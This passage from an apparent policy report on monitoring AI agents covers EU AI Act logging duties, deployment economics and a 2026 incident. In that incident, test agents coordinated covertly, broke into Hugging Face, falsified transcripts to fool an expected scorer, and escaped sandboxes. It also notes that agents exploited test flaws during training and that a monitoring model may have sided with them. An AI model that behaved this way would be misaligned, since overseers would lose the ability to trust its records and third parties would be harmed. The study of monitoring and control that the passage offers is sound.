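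Privacy, unlike storage costs, also gives the bank a reason to keep less than a full record. In a year it would accumulate news stories and machine-written suspicions about 1.1 million applicants, most of whom had done nothing wrong. A thief or a curious employee could read these files. The bank could reduce that risk by keeping full records for a limited time, letting an officer open a file only after a complaint or an alert, and giving its analysts totals instead of files. But then nobody would browse the files, and browsing is how people found many of the silent failures in Wu's study of the personal-assistant agent.

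### Contracts under which the developer keeps nothing

Some developers offer business customers a contract under which they delete each request and its answer after processing. A bank has good reason to want this because it leaves fewer copies of its clients' data. Pratt and Tanjaya, in a paper that NIST's survey quotes, note that privacy commitments to business customers can block the sharing of information about how AI systems behave. They add that activity logs may contain personal data that companies can't legally share without consent.

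If the bank has saved everything it sent and received, it loses fairly little in a single case. It can send the same text to the same version of the model and see whether the refusal recurs. But it can't recover the original chain of thought if the developer supplied only a summary and then deleted the rest. A rerun would produce new reasoning, which might differ from the original.

The developer loses more, because some patterns are visible only across customers. If a fraudster hides the same instruction in documents sent to ten banks, each bank sees one odd document. The developer could connect the ten only if it had kept something from each. It can still run monitors while it processes a request, and the contract could let it keep a short note of any alarm. But a monitor can't flag an attack that nobody recognises until a month later.

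Better contract terms could recover some of this evidence. For example, the developer could encrypt the full chain of thought, give the encrypted copy to the bank and keep only the key. Neither could read it alone, but they could open it together if a client complained. The developer might still refuse such terms, since a competitor posing as a customer could use the reasoning to train its own model.

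### Models that anyone can download

If the bank ran an open-weight model, which anyone can download, the bank would hold all of the model's records of the refusal and the developer would hold none.

Workshop participants saw this as a problem for monitoring, and one described open-weight models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". A developer that finds a dangerous fault can publish a corrected version, but can't make anyone install it and may not know who is running the old one. Another participant pointed out that people can retrain such models to produce child sexual abuse material, and believed that many organisations don't monitor for this.

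An open-weight model can therefore narrow the observability gap for the bank while widening it for everyone else. No developer or central monitor sees all of the model's use, and that will be hard to change, because keeping data from outsiders is a main reason to run a model oneself. A rule that let developers see how people use downloaded models would remove that benefit.

### What the EU AI Act requires

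The AI Act divides responsibility between a provider, which develops a system or has one developed and puts it into service under its own name, and a deployer, which uses it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* reproduces these definitions, which cover systems a company builds for its own use. A bank that builds an agent on a rented model would therefore probably be both the agent's provider and its deployer. The model's developer has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model.

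Four articles deal with logs and monitoring, and they apply only to high-risk systems. The Omnibus postponed three of them. The original date for most systems was 2 August 2026.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime | 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as education and justice; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
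| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs that are under its control | Same dates |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system according to its instructions for use, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Same dates |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime | 2 August 2026, but see below |

The Omnibus postponed the rules that define a high-risk system but not Article 72 itself, so the article seems to have little practical effect before December 2027. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for the monitoring plans that the article requires.

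These duties would give a regulator many more records than many companies now keep, but they have large gaps. *Article 12*, in the European Commission's text, lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the logs must help to identify risks and support monitoring, but Article 12 doesn't mention tool calls or messages between agents. A log that recorded "adverse coverage found" without the news article itself might or might not be enough.

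The phrase "under their control" matters more because it limits which logs must be kept. *Article 26*, also in the Commission's text, applies that limit to deployers, and according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, Article 19 applies it to providers. The bank must keep its own logs, but neither article obliges it to obtain the model's full chain of thought or the search company's ranking.

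Keeping logs for six months would have been enough to investigate all the silent failures in Wu's study, the longest of which lasted 60 days. It may be too short for harms that build up slowly, such as a small bias in refusals. Other laws can lengthen the period, and data-protection law can shorten it. A retention policy also doesn't guarantee that a company has the logs. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, observes that mid-sized companies often can't prove that their policies cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

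The four articles may not apply to the bank's agent at all. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, note that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that assess a person's creditworthiness but exempts those that detect financial fraud, so an agent that checks identities and looks for reports of fraud could fall outside it. If the bank puts a high-risk agent into service before December 2027, these duties apply only if the bank later makes significant changes to the agent's design. Replacing the underlying model might count as such a change.

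Banks meet the deployer's monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial-services law, so the Act may add little to what supervisors already expect of them.

These logs would also miss some failures of human review. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs and tool calls leave out how people and AI systems divide the work and whether anyone exercises real oversight. At the bank, a complete technical log could show that an officer approved the refusal but not whether the officer had opened the article. The bank could easily record which documents each reviewer opens, although its staff might object to the surveillance.

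### What rules could change

Much of the bank's limit of access comes from contracts it could renegotiate. It could require the news-search company to supply the full list of results and to announce changes to its software, and it could ask the model's developer to run a probe on disputed cases. A small bank may lack the bargaining power to get these terms, but the law can help. Article 25 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The Omnibus adds fines for companies that don't comply. If the bank's agent counted as high-risk, this requirement would probably do more to close the bank's observability gap than the logging rules.

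Standards could settle what a trace must contain, and Srikumar and Nguyen want a shared format to specify who can read the trace and how long a company keeps it. The EU's standards for high-risk systems are late, which was one reason for the postponement, but their absence is a temporary problem.

Gardhouse and colleagues are less optimistic about disclosure rules. They argue that agents widen the gaps between what developers, providers and deployers know, and that disclosure by providers doesn't solve the problem of responsibility divided among many companies. The woman's refusal partly supports them. All the companies could disclose what they have and still not learn that she was the wrong person, because none of them has asked her.

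Other limits would remain because people want them. Applicants don't want strangers reading their files, developers don't want competitors to have their models' reasoning, and the public has an interest in keeping fraud investigations secret. A legislator could override any of these limits, but many people would find the consequences unacceptable.

A trusted inspector can ease the conflict by reading records without publishing them. The Omnibus lets the EU's AI Office order companies to retain data and provide access to their systems, mainly where the same company makes both the model and the system. National authorities would supervise the bank's agent because it runs on another company's model. Bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law can also obtain documents through those authorities.

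However, an inspector with full access still has to choose which files to read, and random checks would rarely find a mistake as uncommon as this one. Complaints would be a better guide, but the woman can complain about the article only if someone tells her it exists.

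## What operators missed in the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Unlike the bank, which lacks much of the evidence about its own agent, OpenAI had nearly all of the evidence about its agents. It had trained the models, ran them on its own computers and kept their full chains of thought. The break-in began on 11 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July, after Hugging Face had locked them out and announced the attack.

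This was an internal test rather than a customer deployment, and OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its customers' agents run with. Two detailed reports appeared on 26 August, one of them OpenAI's own technical report. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two staff of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and one researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. It describes what the three learned from six days at OpenAI's offices.

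### How 700 agents came to attack Hugging Face

The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known flaw. The agent must use the flaw to break in and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, as proof. Some of the tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't allow a break-in. The 898 tasks include 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other were among those 198.

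OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which could run for days. About 95% of those involved in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and about 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but all of them could install software from a shared server.

On 8 July an agent with an impossible task found that it could create folders on this server and that other agents could read their names. It created a folder whose name was a request for help. Six hours later, 76 agents had posted almost 2,000 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

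The agents worked out how to calculate the flags within hours. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a scorer to read the record of each run and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the flags alone would have earned full marks. Hundreds of agents instead spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer they expected.

Some of the agents looked for clues on Hugging Face. They broke in using login credentials that users had left exposed on the internet and previously unknown flaws in the company's software. About 700 agents joined the attack. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories.

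Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few declined to take part. But when Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts, they found between three and six agents that considered telling a human, and none that did.

### When OpenAI learned of each event

| Event | When OpenAI learned of it | Who or what noticed first | Records that existed | When it became public |
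|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May: agents in training start leaving each other messages on the shared server | Late May | An internal team | The messages and the agents' chains of thought | 5 August |
| 26 June: agents gain administrator access to the server | 5 July | A security tool flagged related activity on 27 June | Unauthorised accounts on the server, and transcripts | By 26 August |
| 8 July: agents set up a new message board | By 20 July | Staff investigating the alert of 19 July | 1.2 million entries on the board, and transcripts | 5 August |
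| 11–13 July: agents break into Hugging Face | 20 July | Hugging Face | The same, plus Hugging Face's own records | 16 July; OpenAI's part on 21 July |
| 19 July: agents take over part of OpenAI's own network | 19 July | A security tool | Security logs and transcripts | By 26 August |

The public learned of the message board on 5 August, when OpenAI described it at a security conference, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

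OpenAI found out about the attack almost by accident. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later a security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own network. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them in response to the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

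The agents triggered the alert on 19 July through later activity against OpenAI that was separate from their attack on Hugging Face. If they had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might not have learned of the attack until Hugging Face reported it. Hugging Face would probably have done so eventually, because its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server.

In the customer deployment described earlier, important evidence also came from people outside the technical team. Users of Claude Code saw the fault in their own work and complained that the tool had become forgetful. OpenAI's test agents had no users, so Hugging Face, as the victim, was best placed to notice the problem.

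### Warnings that people saw

On 27 June a security tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Staff traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the shared server as a message board. The on-call staff said there was no need to stop the test.

The agents' traffic crashed the server on 4 July. The next day, staff found the unauthorised administrator account and took the server offline. Rebuilding it also wiped the message board. OpenAI says the leaders of this response did not know about the board or understand its importance, although one team had seen it in late May and others on 27 June. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board a day later.

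Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Better recording would not have helped on 27 June, because staff had the record, read it and understood what the agents were doing. They misjudged how serious it was, and the information didn't reach the people who needed it a week later. The bank would have the same internal limit of access if one team held the traces and another was accountable for the refusals.

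Clearer rules can fix much of this. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. But hindsight makes the old warnings look more obvious than they were, and OpenAI doesn't say how many other alerts its staff were handling in those weeks.

### Chains of thought that nobody read

Before the incident, OpenAI had programs that read the chains of thought of many models in training and most of its internal coding agents, but it did not run them on these tests. The agents wrote openly about the attack for days, and no person or program at OpenAI was reading what they wrote. One agent reasoned that the attack was "outside intended scope" but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

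OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that the company's current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is the best evidence for the tooling view, since it means a somewhat improved version of a tool OpenAI already had would have caught the agents in time. The claim is plausible because the agents' reasoning was so explicit.

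Testing OpenAI's monitors on this incident probably overstates how well they work, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make them better at finding this kind of behaviour. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate. If the monitor had wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 running agents, staff would have had 200 false alarms to clear, which would take 100 hours at 30 minutes each. Finally, an alert prevents nothing unless someone acts on it, and nobody stopped the test on 27 June.

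### What three investigators established in six days

Wijk and colleagues visited OpenAI three times between 29 July and 16 August. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out what this selection could miss, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts with full chains of thought. The investigators also had a copy of the board.

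They could not have read all 1,300 transcripts themselves. Many were millions of tokens long. If the average was two million, three people reading 250 words a minute for 12 hours a day would have finished about two in six days. So they had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits that OpenAI provided free.

Sol produced over a thousand pages of analysis, some of it wrong. It overlooked a large amount of data when making one chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to side with the agent it was reading about. For example, when an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

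Sol was also one of the two models that had carried out the attack. Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that Sol deliberately misled them, though they found no specific case of it lying. The bank would face a milder version of this problem if it used the same model as both agent and monitor. The investigators believe a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors, but nobody had that much time.

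| Question | What the investigators found | What they could not establish |
|---|---|---|
| How many agents took part? | About 1,200 used the board and about 700 joined the attack | How many communicated only by other routes |
| How complete were the records? | They had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board | What was in the rest |
| Why did agents join the attack? | Of 100 that joined in the busiest hour, 97 wrote about getting information on the scorer or access to it | Whether Sol had classified the reasons correctly |
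| Why did the attack fade? | Many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July | What stopped them |
| Did agents falsify records? | At least 96 transcripts contained falsified entries | Whether there were subtler falsifications |
| How did the behaviour arise? | Outside the agreed scope | They could not run the main model |

To estimate how complete the transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their agents had written well over 95% of the messages. The transcripts had gaps, partly because the agents' virtual machines sometimes reset and erased recent activity. They also lacked timestamps for each action, so the investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 timestamps that OpenAI had retrieved.

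### Records that were hard to interpret

The agents wrote to each other in long strings of abbreviations, task numbers and invented terms. An agent named "PHASEONE" had sent hundreds of assignments to others, but until their third visit the investigators thought the name referred to a stage in one of the agents' projects. The name was in the records from the start, so more of the same records would not by themselves have corrected the mistake. The larger set of transcripts did help, because it let the investigators trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it.

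The two reports also differ on why the agents attacked. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on attempts to find or steal the answers. The reports differ partly in emphasis, because most agents wrote about both goals. Of the 100 agents in the busiest hour, 89 also mentioned looking for solutions or for records of other agents' attempts.

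Knowing the agents' motive would help OpenAI prevent a repeat. If they were trying to get the answers, OpenAI could store the answers more securely. If they were trying to fool a scorer, it might help more to tell them how the scoring works or to let them report that a task is impossible, which OpenAI is now training its models to do.

### Falsified transcripts

The agents worked on ways to change their transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them. They eventually learned to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. In one trial, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST".

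Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in 96 of their transcripts, or about 7%. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since their search missed some cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board. At least 20% of the agents wrote about wanting to tamper with their transcripts, or around 50% under a looser definition.

All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious trials. Agents also tried to delete evidence, but the investigators found no case where this worked. They acknowledge that very good tampering would leave nothing to find, but they think this unlikely because they would expect to see some attempts of middling quality as well. This argument is sensible for the days they studied. It is weaker for what came afterwards, because the agents gained much more control over OpenAI's systems on 19 July, and OpenAI copied the message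 board a day later.

OpenAI's report says that no tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts, which OpenAI supplied. The claim could still be true if the monitors read a different log from the one OpenAI gave the investigators, but neither report explains the discrepancy. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report when they published theirs, and checking its claims was not part of their task.

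### Tooling problem or structural limit

The failures in this incident had several causes, and better tools would have helped with some more than others.

| Failure | Type | Would better tools have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody monitored the test agents' chains of thought | A record nobody read | Yes, and OpenAI already had most of the tool |
| Staff let the test continue on 27 June | A record that people read but misjudged | Not much; it needed clearer rules |
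| Resets erased parts of transcripts | No record | Yes |
| Agents falsified tool calls | A record that could not be trusted | Largely, if the log was beyond the agents' reach |
| Investigators misread names and could not settle motives | A record that could not be interpreted | Partly |

Inadequate tooling explains most of what went wrong before 20 July, and none of the failures required a structural limit. The records existed and were candid, and three outsiders with an unreliable assistant could reconstruct most of the events in six days.

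Reconstructing an attack is easier than catching one, though. The investigators knew that an attack had happened and roughly when, and they could take weeks over their account. Once the agents could run commands on one of Hugging Face's servers, they gained administrative control across several groups of its machines in less than 13 hours. A monitor has to detect such an attack among thousands of other runs within hours.

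The falsified transcripts are the main evidence for the structural view, but the 7% figure overstates the damage they did. The agents had to prepare each falsification with commands that appeared in the same transcript, and they did not alter their chains of thought. A log that the agents could not alter would also have recorded the real commands.

The agents' reason for tampering is more worrying than the amount. They falsified the record of their actions because they expected a program to judge it. They did not try to falsify their reasoning, and Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. If later models learn that monitors read their reasoning, they may disguise it too. Astra's results suggest that some models can. Better monitoring could then make the records less reliable. Operators might have to keep replacing their tools, though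 this would not be a limit in principle.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers say stronger security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI had validated its sandbox before the test, but the agents escaped by combining flaws nobody knew about.

### Calls for independent investigations

METR wants companies to track incidents like the one involving Hugging Face and to investigate the worst thoroughly, with independent researchers leading or reviewing those investigations. It also wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

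METR's investigators could not study the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident, or its training, which was outside the agreed scope. The scope also excluded the safeguards, OpenAI's handling of the incident, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI chose the dates and could remove any non-public information from the report. It limited the investigators to 30 direct quotations from the chains of thought, although their private report to OpenAI had contained over 100.

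The investigators accepted no payment apart from the computing credits, and say they noted in the report any cuts by OpenAI that were important to their conclusions. They stand by those conclusions, but admit that they considered whether a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some drafting decisions.

A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on LessWrong called the investigation's terms extremely restrictive. The reader wanted access and editorial independence like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States, and suggested requiring this by law for sufficiently severe incidents. OpenAI did supply more data when the investigators asked, so the arrangement worked better than its terms might suggest. But it depended on OpenAI's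 goodwill, and a company with more to hide could decline to invite investigators. Better monitoring software would not remove this limit on access, though legal powers could.

### Incidents that nobody noticed

According to The Decoder, METR has recorded 44 incidents in which large companies' agents defied their users' wishes, escaped from a test or fabricated results. These cases don't show how many others went unnoticed. There were about 44 others if people detect half of such incidents, and about 400 if they detect one in ten.

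Known incidents are also unlikely to be typical. The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents and a victim with its own security staff. A single agent that misused one password and then finished its task would have been much harder to notice. Investigators can reconstruct only incidents that somebody detected and that left usable records, which biases the evidence towards the tooling view. Similarly, the falsifications they find are likely to be the clumsy ones.

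Operators can look for missed incidents by running new monitors on old records. After the attack, OpenAI searched millions of past runs and found misconduct that had earned agents rewards during training. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent exploited a flaw in the test to access the original and copied it into its answer. The grader accepted the answer, so training made the model more likely to do this again.

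## Deployment decisions if the gap cannot be closed

The bank has to decide what its agent may do before anyone knows whether better tools will close the observability gap. Waiting for proof could delay the decision indefinitely. If the bank gives the agent full authority now, it relies on its monitors and staff to catch most serious mistakes in time. A short calculation shows how good they would have to be, and how much that depends on what the bank lets the agent do.

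### An invented break-even example

The numbers in this example are invented. An operator runs an agent that does 1 million tasks a year. Each task is worth $2 after running costs, so the agent brings in $2 million a year. It also causes 10 serious failures a year. A failure costs $20,000 if the operator catches it early enough to, for instance, recall a payment the same day, and $500,000 if the operator finds it months later.

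If the operator catches a share q of the failures early, the yearly loss is:

10 × ($20,000 × q + $500,000 × (1 − q)) = $5,000,000 − $4,800,000 × q

Deployment is profitable only if failures cost less than $2 million a year, so the operator has to catch 62.5% of them early to break even. At 60% it loses $120,000 a year, and at 70% it makes $360,000.

Now suppose the operator narrows the agent's permissions so that a late failure can't cost more than $100,000. It could set a limit on payments, or hold each one for a day before releasing it. Even if the operator catches nothing early, ten failures cost at most $1 million, which is half of what the agent brings in, so deployment is profitable without early detection.

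Narrow permissions usually make an agent less useful, so the last column of the table assumes that they also reduce its value by 30%.

| Failures caught early | Wide permissions | Late losses capped at $100,000 | Same cap, agent worth 30% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −$3.00 million | +$1.00 million | +$0.40 million |
| 40% | −$1.08 million | +$1.32 million | +$0.72 million |
| 62.5% | 0 | +$1.50 million | +$0.90 million |
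| 85% | +$1.08 million | +$1.68 million | +$1.08 million |
| 100% | +$1.80 million | +$1.80 million | +$1.20 million |

If the cap makes the agent 30% less valuable, wide permissions are better only when the operator catches more than 85% of failures early. The cap also reduces the value of better monitoring. Each extra percentage point of early detection saves $48,000 a year under wide permissions, compared with $8,000 under the cap.

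In cases like this one, poor observability is first a reason to limit an agent's authority and make its actions reversible, and only then a reason not to use it. The bank could let its agent open accounts with low initial limits and draft refusals. An officer would recheck the applicant's identity before any refusal goes out, without needing to know how the model reasons.

### Choosing without knowing which view is right

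Suppose early detection will reach 90% if the gap is a tooling problem and stay at 40% if it is structural. Wide permissions would earn $1.32 million a year in the first case and lose $1.08 million in the second. Narrow permissions, which make the agent less useful, would earn $1.12 million in the first case and $0.72 million in the second.

An operator that considers the two views equally likely should expect $0.12 million a year from wide permissions and $0.92 million from narrow ones. If it chooses narrow permissions and the tools turn out to be excellent, it gives up $0.2 million a year until it widens them. If it chooses wide permissions and the tools turn out to be inadequate, it makes $1.8 million a year less than it would have with narrow ones. Wide permissions therefore have the higher expected return only if the operator is more than 90% confident in the tooling view.

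People on both sides can therefore agree on much of what to do now, but their long-term plans would differ. An operator that expects the gap to close will design its system so that permissions are easy to widen later, while one that doesn't will train permanent staff for the decisions the agent will never be allowed to make alone.

A regulator who thinks the observability gap is a tooling problem would set temporary limits that end when operators meet a standard for detection, while one who thinks it is structural would make the limits permanent. A regulator who is unsure could tie an agent's authority to the measured performance of its operator's monitor, for example by letting the agent make large payments only if the monitor catches 90% of planted failures. That rule works in either case, as long as the planted failures resemble real ones.

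Regulators also have to consider losses that the operator doesn't pay for. If customers bear $350,000 of each late loss, the operator pays only $150,000. It then makes $500,000 a year even if it catches nothing early, but the operator and its customers together lose $3 million. The refused woman's lost business would not appear in the bank's accounts, so even a rational bank might spend too little on finding such mistakes.

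Making operators liable for these losses would help, but liability often depends on what the operator could have known. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann points out that negligence law judges an action by what was knowable beforehand. An operator that kept poor records might escape liability because it didn't know what its agent was doing. To prevent this, the law would also have to require operators to make a reasonable effort to find out.

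### Where the example fails

The example no longer holds when a single failure can cost more than the operator will ever earn. Suppose the same agent could also cause a loss of $1 billion. To keep the expected cost of such failures below $1 million a year, they must happen less than once in a billion tasks. By the earlier rule for a record without failures, the operator would need about 3 billion clean tasks, or 3,000 years of work, to show this. An average is also the wrong measure here, because a bankrupt company can't make up the loss in later years, and people who are killed can't be compensated.

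OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on severe risks that happen too fast to stop or can't be remedied. The *Preparedness Framework* itself defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If a model reaches Critical, the framework's highest capability level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. When potential losses are this large, limited observability can be a good reason not to run a system at all.

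The cap can also fail. A limit on each payment does little if the same fault recurs in 10,000 tasks before anyone notices, since 10,000 losses of $100,000 also add up to $1 billion. The operator needs a limit on the total as well. A cap also fails if the agent can get around its permissions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that took an hour to find a way out of its sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs), where earlier models had given up.

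### Constraint instead of monitoring

Some people think monitoring is the wrong approach altogether and operators should instead build agents that can't do serious harm. In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann illustrates this with an agent that can send emails, query a database and browse the web. The operator has installed a filter that checks outgoing emails for sensitive information, but the agent puts the information into a web address and opens that address in the browser, which the filter doesn't cover. The filter also looks for credit card numbers, which the agent can't access. McCann calls this kind of useless check "governance theater".

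The operator could add a filter for the browser, then another for the next gap. McCann argues that each new layer takes more resources and catches less, so the remaining risk becomes small but never reaches zero. If every action has to go through a single gate instead, the browser can't bypass it. On McCann's own system, the gate caused no measurable delay. The median run took 0.23 milliseconds with it and 0.24 without.

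That measurement covers 50 runs of software that McCann designed, and the gate checked only permissions. A gate would stop the leak only if someone had written a rule against sending that data to that address. McCann acknowledges that the approach may slow development.

Srikumar and Nguyen agree that sandboxes and limits on capability matter. They answer the objection by arguing that relying on these constraints alone means assuming people can predict failures, and that monitoring is meant for the failures they can't predict.

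The reply is right about the refused applicant, because the agent did nothing the bank had forbidden. But the reply understates how useful constraints are. A payment limit works even if nobody predicted why the agent would make a bad payment. The operator only has to predict the kind of harm, and it can often do that without knowing the cause. Monitoring is most useful for kinds of harm that nobody thought to limit, and for mistakes that look like permitted work.

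Strict rules can also block legitimate requests. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), whom Großmann cites, studied attacks that mislead an agent about its situation, and argue that any fixed policy will either let some of these attacks through or block legitimate requests. For example, a rule that the bank's agent must never act on instructions found in a document would stop some attacks, but it would also stop the agent from following a harmless note that asks the bank to write to the company's new address.

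After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a mix of safeguards that changes as a model moves towards release. During training, when OpenAI is less sure how a model will behave, it depends more on sandboxing and monitoring, and gives the model no live internet access. Once people use the model for practical work, it needs wider access, so OpenAI depends more on the model's good behaviour and on controls built into the product. A company that wants a useful agent therefore has to loosen its early restrictions on access.

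### Monitoring by risk

Srikumar and Nguyen say that companies now decide what to monitor based on their engineering budgets. They compare this to a hospital choosing which patients to monitor based on the price of the sensors. They want operators to concentrate on high-stakes deployments. An agent that checks loan applications for compliance needs more attention than one that summarises meetings.

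They also advise against recording every reasoning step and tool call. For the bank, the savings seem too small to justify an incomplete record, since a full one would cost about half a cent per application. Having models and people examine the records is the expensive part, so it makes more sense to choose by risk which records they examine. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. An operator that spends $1 million a year running agents would pay about $200,000 to monitor everything this way, or $20,000 to monitor the riskiest tenth.

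The weakness of this approach is that the operator has to know which tenth is the riskiest. Before July 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the activities it considered most dangerous, but these did not include the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI still chooses what to monitor by risk, but now relies less on its expectations about each activity. It requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August, when it decided that Astra might have Critical hacking abilities, it extended this requirement to everything Astra does with tools. An operator that can't afford such wide coverage could spend a small part of its budget on random checks of activities it considers safe, to find out whether it has misjudged any.

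### Staged release

An operator can also start with a few users or tasks and expand if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI reports that it gave a limited group of staff monitored access to a long-running internal model, which then behaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had not revealed. OpenAI withdrew the model and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause it.

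OpenAI then replayed some situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the following weeks.

The early failures are a good argument for starting small, because they did little harm and OpenAI learned from them. The replay is weaker evidence that the safeguards work in general, since OpenAI tested them on the kinds of failure it had designed them to catch. OpenAI published the account on 20 July, the day it discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. That attack came from a separate test, and a staged release can't reveal failures in activities outside it.

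Small stages also tend to miss rare failures. In the break-even example, the agent fails seriously about once in 100,000 tasks. If the operator begins with a trial of 50,000 tasks, it has a 61% chance of seeing no serious failure. The trial can still reveal common faults, but a clean result isn't enough reason to remove the cap.

### Relying on a track record

In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek discuss computer simulations too complex for anyone to follow. They defend computational reliabilism, the view that people can be justified in trusting a result if the process that produced it is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. On this view, people need evidence that the process is reliable but don't need an account of every step.

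Durán and Formanek name four sources of such evidence, and the bank could look for each of them:

- Verification and validation: the agent reaches the right decision on old applications where the bank knows the answer.
- Robustness: the decision stays the same after changes that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the documents.
- A history of successes and failures: the bank knows how often similar agents have gone wrong in similar work.
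- Expert knowledge: compliance officers judge that the methods and results make sense.

Doctors sometimes prescribe medicines before anyone knows how they work. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane didn't show how it works until 1971. In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London used aspirin and lithium to argue that doctors may reasonably use accurate AI systems that they can't explain. Regulators approve a medicine mainly because controlled trials show that it helps more than it harms. By the same reasoning, the bank could use an opaque agent if trials showed that it made fewer serious mistakes than the bank's staff.

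The comparison with drugs is weaker for agents. A tablet sold this year contains the same compound as one from the trial, but the bank's agent changes whenever someone updates the model or the instructions. An agent may also recognise that it is being tested, which a compound can't do. Astra wrote about being in a test in half of Apollo's samples.

An agent's record in one setting may not carry over to another either. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic had Claude run a small vending business in its office. At first it lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost, but months later, with better models and tools, it did much better. The same system was then tried at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The losses were small because the agent controlled little money.

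Reliabilism also requires someone to notice the failures. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it in 2004, after a trial comparing it with a placebo showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Doctors could not easily see this in individual patients, because a heart attack caused by the drug looks like any other. The bank could make a similar comparison by giving a random sample of applications to officers who don't know what the agent decided. If the agent refused many more of these applicants than the officers did, the bank would know that something was wrong, even if it didn't yet know the cause.

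The agent in the break-even example avoids serious failure in 99.999% of its tasks, but with wide permissions it can still lose $3 million a year. A track record is therefore a better basis for trust when the operator has also limited the cost of each failure.

### Safety cases

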